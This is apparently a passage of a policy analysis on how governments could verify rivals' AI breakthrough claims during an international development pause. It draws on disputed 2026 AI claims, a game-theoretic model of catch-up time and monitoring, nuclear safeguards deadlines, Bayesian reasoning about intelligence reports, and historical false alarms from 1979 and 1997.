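On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found a new enzyme system in jumbo phages, a group of viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and a repeating DNA pattern near their genes resembles one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. About 950 agents had searched for 21 hours "with only high-level direction from our scientists", in Anthropic's words. Amodei called it a "Claude-led discovery" of a possible new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

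The talk of gene editing was premature, because nobody had shown what the system does. According to Scripps News, Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist not involved in the work, said the results were interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, also challenged the credit. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, confirmed that many people in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description. It accepted that earlier research had identified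 the underlying enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* Mestre says his group had found the pattern more than a year earlier.

So the Copenhagen group very probably made the discovery first, but it is much harder to establish whether Claude made it independently. Mestre had used Claude for years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, though he says he cannot be sure. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV reports no established evidence that it used his work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats by reading the DNA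 directly. The transcripts are decent evidence of how Claude worked during the search, but they cannot rule out that something in its training had prepared it to notice the repeats.

A rival government would care much less about the enzymes than about how much human help Claude had, because self-improving AI depends on machines doing research that people used to do. Outsiders would find "with little human help" the hardest claim in the month-12 report to check.

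### A real advance that looked like hype

Disbelieving every such announcement because of these cases would have served a government badly in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

There were good reasons to doubt the claim. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge published no proof that a person could read, and he conceded that his account of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". His employer was also about to list its shares. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* estimated that checking could take weeks.

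Confirming the proof took about a day. Alpöge had released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is actually the Riemann Hypothesis, so mathematicians had to check that too. On 21 November, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could not certify how Alpöge and Claude had divided the work. The evidence that Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end is still mainly Alpöge's account.

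In December the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in current use. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that the agency saw no immediate and widespread threat and that experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Government agencies and competing companies had put their names to this warning, though anyone who remembered the fake Q* document might still have dismissed it. This case most resembles the month-12 report, because the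 people who knew how big the advance was could not say.

### How long each claim took to settle

The table shows what a reasonably careful rival could have believed at each date. Day 1 for DeepSeek is 27 January 2025, when the cost claim shook the markets. The 2026 cases do not reach day 180 until 2027.

| Claim | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | OpenAI may have a dangerous breakthrough | The project exists, but accounts of it conflict | Probably hype, which was wrong |
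| DeepSeek's cost | Catching up costs under $6 million | The figure covers one run, and the total is far higher but unknown | Little change |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | A near-perfect score, up from 7.8 percent | A large advance, to 62.7 percent like for like | – |
| Enzyme discovery | Claude made a discovery almost alone | Others knew of the system, and Claude's independence is in dispute | – |
| Riemann proof | Probably wrong, like earlier claims | Correct, as checkers had certified on day 2 | – |

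How quickly a claim was settled depended mostly on what its makers had released. Anyone with enough computing power could check Alpöge's code, and ARC Prize published its two scores together. DeepSeek had explained its figure a month before the panic, so a careful reader could correct the claim. But its total spending was still private on day 180, and it gave a figure for R1's additional training, $294,000, only in September 2025. Q* stayed unclear until OpenAI released a product. The enzyme dispute may never be fully settled unless outsiders can examine Claude's training data and the record of its search.

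A report of secret self-improving AI would most resemble the cases of Q* and the enzymes, because the evidence would be held by a laboratory that does not want to share it. A government without access to that laboratory should expect to wait months to learn whether the report is true.

### Who gains from exaggeration

Companies have an interest in exaggerating their progress. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion when it announced the enzymes, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI had a product to sell when it promoted Astra's score. But companies with a motive to exaggerate can still make true claims, as the Riemann proof showed.

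Exaggerating a rival's progress helps people who want money or fewer restrictions. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the resulting "missile gap". In September 1961, after about four years of uncertainty, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only about 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. DeepSeek's supposed training cost of $5.6 million was useful to opponents of chip export controls, who could argue that the controls had failed. By contrast, American companies that had told investors AI needed vast spending had an interest in stressing DeepSeek's hidden costs.

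Companies now announce advances to attract customers and investors, but during a pause, a laboratory that was breaking the limits would keep quiet. More of the remaining news would come from whistleblowers, spies and people who wanted the pause to end, and outsiders could find it hard to tell their stories apart. The owners of idle laboratories would also lose money every month, so they would have more to gain from a rumour of foreign cheating in month 12 than in month 1.

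## How much time a party has to respond

A government that hears of secret work in a rival's laboratory may need months to find out whether the report is true. Whether it has that long depends on how quickly the rival can turn a secret start into a lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this for two countries that have agreed to pause. The country that is ahead when the pause begins is the leader, and the other is the follower.

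Suppose the follower secretly resumes development. The leader then has to detect the work, consult the follower, verify what it has found and restart its own laboratories. Its laboratories stay idle all this time while the follower gains on them, so the leader keeps its lead only if

detection + consultation + verification + restart < catch-up time,

where catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stands. Gan names only two delays, one before detection and one for carrying out the response. Consultation and verification belong in the response delay, because the leader is still waiting while they go on. The scheduled end of the pause also limits the danger. If the pause has three months left to run, the leader will be idle for at most three more months.

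### The catch-up formula

A follower makes progress by doing its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered. It might, for instance, copy the leader's methods, train on the outputs of the leader's models or steal the models themselves. Gan calls this transfer "diffusion".

Let G be the gap in capability between the two countries, a the progress that the follower makes each month through its own research, and d the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the rate a + dG. Own research removes a fixed amount each month, but diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the gap is G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

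G(t) = (G₀ + a/d)e^(−d·t) − a/d.

Setting this to zero and solving for the time gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/d, where u = dG₀/a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Gan's main inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. That paper puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the formula requires u to be about 3.9 and d about 0.13. At these values, diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress before the halt. After the halt, the follower closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and needs another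 six to close the rest, because by the end it relies almost entirely on its own research.

Gan's full model also includes growing computing power and AI that speeds up research. When this model is fitted to the same lead and catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured either figure. In the simple formula, diffusion's share would be 58 percent with an eight-month lead and 94 percent with a four-month lead.

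If diffusion is this important, better security at the leading laboratories would add a lot of time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

### Why catch-up gets faster during a pause

The pause in Gan's model stops research on stronger AI but not the growth of computing power, which doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the follower's research would be twice as fast if it resumed after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two.

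Doubling a in the formula halves u, from 3.9 to 1.95, and cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. Quadrupling a cuts the time to about 5.1 months. Gan's full calculation gives similar times of 8.61 months for secret work that begins in month 12 of the pause and 5.74 months for work that begins in month 24.

The gap in capability stays the same, so inspectors could confirm every year that the leader was still six months ahead and miss the change. A detection deadline that is short enough in the first month also becomes too long later. Gan's example is an agreement that aims to detect cheating within a year. If the follower begins secret work in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower caught up with the leader more than a month before the discovery.

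A shorter pause would reduce this danger but also the benefit. In Gan's simulations, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent after a 12-month joint pause with continued safety research, and 7 percent after a 24-month one. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing its AI can also end the danger from the other's. If the follower's programme runs to completion, the probability after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

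### When it pays to comply

Even if the leader has time to respond, the follower may gamble that nobody will notice its work soon enough. Gan therefore adds a game in which each country chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| Gan's example | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

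Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for controlling the technology. The two countries split that 4 equally unless one of them breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Gan then subtracts 0.8 for developing the technology and 0.2 for pausing. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.0. An unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that advances, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

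This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries race. Monitoring helps because a leader that detects secret work in time will restart its laboratories. Racing gives the leader 1.0, while waiting gives it only 0.6. A follower caught in time therefore gets 1.0 from cheating instead of 3.2. If q is the probability of timely detection, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q. Complying gives the follower 2.5, so cheating is no better once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

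Monitoring also has to be affordable. Gan measures its intensity by m, the average number of findings per month it would produce against a country that was cheating. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this chance to be at least 32 percent, so m must be at least 0.383/w. For a 12-month window, the minimum is about 0.032, or an average of one finding every 31 months.

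Each country pays 27 × m for the monitoring and gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. Neither will pay more than it gains, so the participation condition is that m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If responding takes no time, the window equals the catch-up time, which falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

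Deterrence in this sense is a low standard, because a country that cheats when the chance of detection is 32 percent still succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government might want to stop most breakouts, not just make them unprofitable, but in Gan's example it could not get enough monitoring to do so. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would catch only about 49 percent of cheating attempts in time.

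Gan also finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium however much monitoring the countries buy, because a country that expects the other to advance does best to advance too. Breakthrough news can therefore end an agreement that passes both of Gan's tests. At the minimum level of monitoring, the follower is indifferent between complying and cheating even when it is certain that the leader is complying, so any doubt makes cheating the better choice. With the most monitoring that both would pay for at month 12, and an immediate response, the same payoffs imply that the follower prefers restraint only while it believes the probability that the leader is complying is above about 0.6. A report that lowered this probability from 0.8 to 0.4, as in the earlier stag hunt example, would still make the follower leave.

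### The cost of a month's delay

The time the leader spends on consultation, verification and restarting shortens the window. If these take one month, the catch-up time must be at least 7.89 months instead of 6.89, and if they take two, it must be at least 8.89. Gan calculates that support for cooperation then ends at month 14.8 for a one-month delay and month 10.9 for a two-month delay. Linear interpolation between the catch-up times that Gan lists at six-month intervals gives nearly the same months. So each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

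The last column of this table is arithmetic on Gan's figures: the catch-up time less the critical window of 6.89 months.

| Secret work begins in | Catch-up time (months) | Time left for consultation, verification and restart |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12.00 | 155 days |
| Month 6 | 10.25 | 102 days |
| Month 12 | 8.61 | 52 days |
| Month 18 | 7.10 | 6 days |
| Month 24 | 5.74 | None |

At month 12, the whole response has to fit into about 1.7 months, or 52 days, starting when the leader has a finding. The other 6.89 months are the time available for monitoring to detect the work.

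The 52 days are a limit for the agreement's drafters, but how long the government in the month-12 example has left depends on when the secret work began. If the follower began in month 6, it needs 10.25 months to catch up and has used six, so about four remain. If it began on the first day of the pause, it has already caught up. If it began last week, the leader has more than eight months. An early report may not show when the work began, so an inspection that established the starting date would be nearly as useful as one that confirmed the work.

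A procedure that uses all 52 days would also be unwise, because at that limit both conditions are only just met and the follower is again indifferent between complying and cheating. A rule requiring the leader to give a year's notice before restarting would be far too slow even on the first day of the pause.

Lower monitoring costs leave much more time for talking. At half of Gan's baseline cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, so a response at month 12 could take about 157 days instead of 52. An agreement with a two-month response delay would then be supportable until month 25.4. At double the baseline cost, no agreement is supportable, even at the start.

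A commitment by both countries to do the same amount of safety research would also help. Gan estimates that it would reduce the risk under cooperation by about a third over a 36-month pause, making the agreement more valuable to keep. The critical window would fall to 5.44 months, cooperation would be supportable until month 25.5, and the time a party has to respond at month 12 would rise to about 96 days.

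### Assumptions behind the dates

The catch-up time falls in every version of the model Gan tries, but the date at which cooperation fails varies widely. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. If the leader would win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and support ends at month 10.8. If the leader would win 45 percent, support lasts until month 25.7.

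The assumed risks of catastrophe matter even more. In the game they range from 10 to 40 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If the risks match that scenario, a leader that caught the follower cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries have less reason to pay for monitoring, and cooperation stops being supportable at month 0.1. Neither version leaves any time for a response at month 12.

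Gan holds the leader's window, the time the follower would have to respond if the leader cheated, constant at 12 months. Growing computing power should shorten this window too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the window falls to 7.02 months by month 12, and support for cooperation ends at month 12.4. At month 12, the follower could then take only about four days to respond to the leader's cheating.

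Closely matched rivals also have less time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could never start at the baseline cost of monitoring. Scher and colleagues' estimate of around six months for the nearest Chinese company is half what Gan assumes and already shorter than the critical window.

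Every finding in the game is true, public and clear. A real government would get false and ambiguous findings too, and sorting them out would use up some of the 52 days.

The most doubtful assumption is that the follower gains a decisive advantage by catching up. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. But the leader is still first, at month 39.6, to reach the final milestone, which is AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The 52-day limit therefore applies if a temporary lead is itself dangerous, perhaps because the follower could use it for an attack. If only the final milestone matters, the leader could take much longer to respond to this follower.

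The steady loss of time also depends on how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, support would end at month 10.9. If the agreement also stopped the supply of chips from growing, the follower's research would not speed up during the pause, and the catch-up time would no longer fall for that reason. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project suggests exploring a version of the project's plan that relies mainly on limits on computing power. The suggestion is motivated by the fear that idle chips would make a collapse more dangerous, but such limits would also preserve time to respond.

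### Plan A's covert project

Gan's follower secretly resumes its entire normal programme, with computing power that keeps growing. A project small enough to hide would be slower. One branch of Plan A's scenario describes a covert Chinese project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a standard unit. At the start of 2029, the world in the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents, 400 times as many, and uses about half of them for AI research.

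One reader calculated that the covert project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044. That is more than ten years after the infrastructure for carrying out Plan A is in place in 2030, when an open race would have needed only another year or so. Plan A's team replied that the project would have very little computing power, which is a key driver of progress.

Gan's 12 months and the estimate of more than ten years cover different distances. Gan's follower has to reach a level that the leader has already reached, and can do much of this by copying. Plan A's covert project has to reach superintelligence with very few chips. It can also copy for most of that time, because the open frontier keeps advancing until 2035, when the two countries pause it at the level of top human experts, and by the reader's estimate the project reaches that level only in 2043. But published research would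 give the project methods without the computing power to use them. A government that fears being behind for even a few months should therefore plan around something like Gan's figure, while one that fears losing the race to superintelligence may have years if the covert project stays small.

A small project is less reassuring if it can freely copy others' research. In the simple formula, cutting the follower's own research to a tenth of its speed raises the catch-up time only from 12 months to about 28. Under Gan's square-root rule, a cut that large means a hundredth of the computing power. Plan A makes AI research public, so the same reader objected that a covert project would see almost every new method. The team replied that the plan relies on more chips for progress and limits better algorithms, partly to keep such leaks small. This policy leaves a covert project with a fixed stock of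 chips further behind, but it gives more chips to a government that cheats by taking over its large data centres, openly or secretly.

The size of the covert project is also uncertain. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the team's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the amount in the scenario, although this figure does not account for the chance of later detection. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

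Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that smuggling half a million H100-equivalents is realistic. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. But smugglers only had to get the chips past export controls, while a covert project would also have to run them for years without inspectors finding out.

### Detection deadlines for nuclear material

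Nuclear inspectors already base their deadlines on how quickly a state could cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested the other components. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal takes 7 to 10 days, the same materials in irradiated fuel take 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months.

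In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the agency set goals for detecting a sudden diversion that roughly follow these times:

| Material | Goal for detection |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is not in irradiated fuel | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium and other material that needs further processing | One year |

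The IAEA could allow more time if it had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The 2022 edition of its glossary keeps the conversion times but describes inspection plans tailored to each state.

These goals are less strict than they look. A month is at least three times as long as a state would need to convert plutonium metal into bomb parts. The goals also cover only detection. An inspector who discovers a diversion just as the parts are ready may have met the deadline, but diplomats then have only as long to respond as the state takes to assemble the bomb.

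An AI agreement that copied the IAEA's method should therefore subtract the time needed for a response when setting a deadline for detection, and would need to shorten that deadline as the pause went on. Plutonium takes as long to convert in the tenth year of an agreement as in the first, but Gan's catch-up time falls every month. If consultation, verification and restarting took one month, inspectors would have 11 months to detect secret work that began at the start of the pause, about 7.6 months for work that began in month 12, and 4.7 months for work that began in month 24.

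Alternatively, countries can pause at a lower level of AI capability so that they have more time to respond. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, takes this idea from the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It proposes setting the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build a gravely dangerous system from there. The regulator would lower the level again if someone leaked a better algorithm. The post proposes more than one year because AI progress is hard to predict, and a team expected to need three years might need only one.

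This two-year margin could require countries to give up AI systems they already have or cut their supply of chips, because the post estimates that AI that can fully improve itself is only one to two years away at current rates. It suggests destroying the trained parameters of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. A government that gave up such systems would gain time to investigate a report like the one in month 12, but it would first have to trust its rival to do the same.

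## Rules for acting on ambiguous evidence

Time to investigate helps only if the government knows how to use what it learns. In the month-12 example, it has to estimate from the evidence how likely the report is to be true. It also has to decide how likely the report would have to be to justify leaving the agreement, which depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A government that confuses these two judgments may think a report is probable because it is frightening.

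### How much a signal should change the estimate

Suppose the government puts the chance of a secret programme at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. It then receives a signal, such as a whistleblower's account, that is four times as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the government multiplies its odds by four. It does so again for each further signal of the same strength that is independent of the earlier ones.

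| Independent signals | Odds of a real violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| 4 | 256 to 19 | 93% |

These numbers are illustrative. If a signal is four times likelier when a report is true than when it is false, a government that began at even odds would reach 80 percent confidence in the report. A government that began at 20 percent would reach 50 percent after one such signal and 80 percent after two. Two governments can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether the report is true.

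The multiplication overstates the probability when signals share a source. If one whistleblower talks to a newspaper, an allied spy agency and a legislator, the government may receive three reports of a single signal. Its estimate that the programme exists should then be 17 percent, not 77. Partial overlap also lowers the estimate substantially. Suppose each signal appears 80 percent of the time if the programme exists and 20 percent of the time if it does not, and there is an even chance that the second report merely repeats the first. Two reports are then six times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not, rather than 16 times, and the probability that it exists is 24 percent rather than 46.

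### The probability at which leaving pays

Let p be the probability that the violation is real. In Gan's payoffs, a government that leaves over a false report gives up a shared pause worth 2.5 for a race worth 1.0, and so loses 1.5. One that waits through a real breakout gets 0.6 instead of 1.0, and so loses 0.4. Leaving therefore pays only if

0.4p > 1.5(1 − p), or p > 1.5/1.9, which is about 79 percent.

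Three independent signals leave the government just short of this threshold, and a fourth takes it past. The payoffs are illustrative. Every finding in Gan's model is true, so Gan does not derive this threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the rival notices a mistaken restart and responds. If the rival did not respond, the restart would be an unanswered breakout, worth 3.2. A government that hopes its restart will go unanswered therefore has a reason to believe the report, or to say that it does.

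A larger loss from waiting lowers the threshold for leaving. If the loss from waiting through a breakout were 3 instead of 0.4, leaving would be better whenever the probability of a breakout exceeded 33 percent. If it were 28.5, or 19 times the loss from a mistaken exit, the threshold would be 5 percent. A government that feared a loss that large would want to leave before hearing any report, so it should not have signed the agreement.

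The government could also inspect first, instead of leaving now or waiting indefinitely. Suppose an inspection would show conclusively whether the violation is real, and let r be the chance that the response window closes before the inspection ends. If the violation is real, waiting for the result carries an expected loss of 0.4r, so leaving at once is better only when the probability of a violation is above 1.5/(1.5 + 0.4r). The table gives this threshold for the original loss of 0.4 and for a loss of 3.

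| Chance that the window closes during the inspection | Threshold if a breakout costs 0.4 | Threshold if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never leave first | Never leave first |
| 10% | 97% | 83% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 100% | 79% | 33% |

A government that has three signals and fears a loss of 3 should wait for an inspection if there is a 10 percent chance that it will finish too late, but should leave the agreement at once if the chance is 50 percent. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a faster inspection can save an agreement even if the government remains just as suspicious.

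### Living with repeated false alarms

Parties to an agreement that lasts for years will receive many ambiguous reports of a rival's breakthrough. Game theorists study this problem as a repeated game with noise, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate but sometimes misread each other or act by mistake.

Edward Green and Robert Porter, in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), modelled a cartel whose members cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know this. They still have to compete when the price falls below the trigger, because otherwise any of them could cheat and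 blame weak demand.

The punishment must last long enough to deter cheating, but it need not be permanent. Suppose Gan's payoffs are earnings per round, and cheating raises an alarm half the time and compliance a tenth of the time. Cheating gains a country 0.7 and raises the chance of an alarm by 40 percentage points. If each alarm leads to two rounds of racing, the countries pause for ten rounds on average between punishments and earn (10 × 2.5 + 2 × 1.0)/12, or 2.25 a round. Each country then loses 2 × (2.25 − 1.0), or 2.5, when an alarm occurs. The expected loss from cheating is therefore 0.4 × 2.5, or 1.0, which is more than the gain. A single round of racing would be too short to deter cheating. If the first alarm ended the agreement for good, the agreement would have only a 28 percent chance of surviving 12 rounds, even if nobody cheated.

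Racing is a poor temporary punishment for AI, however, because laboratories keep what they learned in two rounds of racing, whereas firms can cut output again after a price war.

Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod, in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), compared ways of recovering from accidental defections. They started with tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. After one accident, two players using it can take turns retaliating indefinitely. A generous version leaves one defection in ten unpunished. A contrite version does not hit back when the other player retaliates for its accidental defection. Generosity worked well against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrition worked even better against those who had, because it restored cooperation quickly and was harder to exploit.

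The accidents in that study were mistaken moves, whereas a false intelligence report is a mistaken perception. The accused country has nothing to be contrite about, so generosity is more useful than contrition when the report arrives. Contrition becomes useful if a government restarts its laboratories and then learns that the report was false. The government would then stop again and would not treat the rival's response to the restart as a new offence.

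George Downs and David Rocke applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). If a state with unreliable intelligence matches every increase it thinks it sees, it will sometimes match one that never happened, and its rival will then see a real increase. The remedy is to ignore apparent increases below a threshold that depends on how good the intelligence is.

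A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but makes real violations harder to detect. Suppose inspectors estimate a country's computing power every month, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 10 percent of the limit. If they raise an alarm whenever the estimate is at least 10 percent over the limit, a country exactly at its limit has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A tolerance of 20 percent reduces this to 24 percent, but inspectors would then detect a real excess of 20 percent in only half of their monthly estimates, instead of 84 percent.

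All three studies assume there will be another round. If a breakthrough could give one side a permanent advantage, a government can safely be generous only about violations it would survive.

### A tremor in the Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997, a prototype data centre for the new nuclear test-ban treaty reported a small seismic event near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, 1997) reports that the centre's initial analysis suggested the event could have been on land and that its signals resembled those of an explosion. Russia was also conducting weapons-related experiments at the site that month, so both the seismic data and the activity at the site seemed to point to a secret test.

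RFE/RL (1997) reported that CIA analysts told senior officials the tremor came from a nuclear explosion, and American officials questioned Moscow about it. Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology. On 27 August the US government released a statement about an event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range, which raised suspicions around the world. But *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* reports that the CIA had the location wrong, citing independent experts and the British, Norwegian and French governments.

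The tremor occurred beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). A small aftershock at the same place a few hours later was also typical of an earthquake. The experiments were already weak evidence, because Russia said they were of a permitted kind that the United States was also conducting in Nevada.

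The CIA's director, George Tenet, finally asked a panel of outside experts to review the case. On 4 November the CIA announced the panel's conclusion that the event was not nuclear, though the panel could not be certain whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. In *Testing the CTB Regime*, the Arms Control Association argues that the panel made the monitoring system look less capable than it was by refusing to call the event an earthquake.

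The review worked, but it took 80 days from the tremor to the announcement. In month 12 of Gan's example, the government has about 52 days for its whole response. The delay in 1997 posed little risk to the United States, since one small Russian test would hardly have changed the balance of power.

### The Soviet brigade in Cuba, 1979

In the summer of 1979, American intelligence correctly concluded that the Soviet Union had a brigade of troops in Cuba, but mistakenly thought the brigade was new.

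In June, President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and the Senate was considering it. Carter's national security adviser had already ordered a review of Soviet forces in Cuba. According to The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America*, the crisis arose because this review re-examined old information, not because the Soviets or Cubans had done anything.

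The press account *Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree* reports that the July finding rested on overheard Soviet references to a brigade, and that the intelligence agencies did not agree on its strength or mission. They also lacked a good baseline. In *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter*, Turner estimated that 500 to 2,000 Soviet personnel had stayed after the 1962 missile crisis, but acknowledged that there had been "no hard count". Soviet soldiers would have mentioned their brigade whether it had arrived that year or 17 years earlier, so the references were strong evidence that it existed but almost no evidence that it was new.

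During the treaty debate, Senator Richard Stone pressed the administration about Soviet forces in Cuba. Officials denied any increase, and Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, supported them. Then someone leaked the intelligence about a Soviet brigade there. Church, facing a difficult re-election, told reporters that the Senate could not ratify the treaty while the brigade remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*. On 5 September, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance called the brigade "a very serious matter" in a State Department *Press Conference* (1979). The committee interrupted its hearings on the treaty that autumn.

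The Soviet government replied that the unit was a training centre that had been in Cuba for 17 years. According to the Wilson Center, the uproar faded once it became clear that the force was left over from the period after the missile crisis, but by then the controversy had sidetracked the SALT II treaty and increased Soviet mistrust of Carter. In *The stupidity of "intelligence"*, Turner later called the episode the most serious intelligence failure of his tenure and said the report played a direct part in scuttling the treaty. The report was not the only cause, since the treaty already had powerful opponents and Carter asked the Senate to postpone it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December.

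Both alarms began with hasty judgements. Foreign governments and independent seismologists could correct the 1997 judgement by examining the tremor themselves, but the public in 1979 had only leaks and official statements about secret intercepts. Church had also committed himself to making the brigade's removal a condition, without allowing for the possibility that the brigade had been there for years.

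### The 2026 accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, the day after the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty expired, a senior American official accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, stated this as fact and also claimed that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling, which weakens a bomb's seismic signal, for instance by setting it off inside a large underground cavity.

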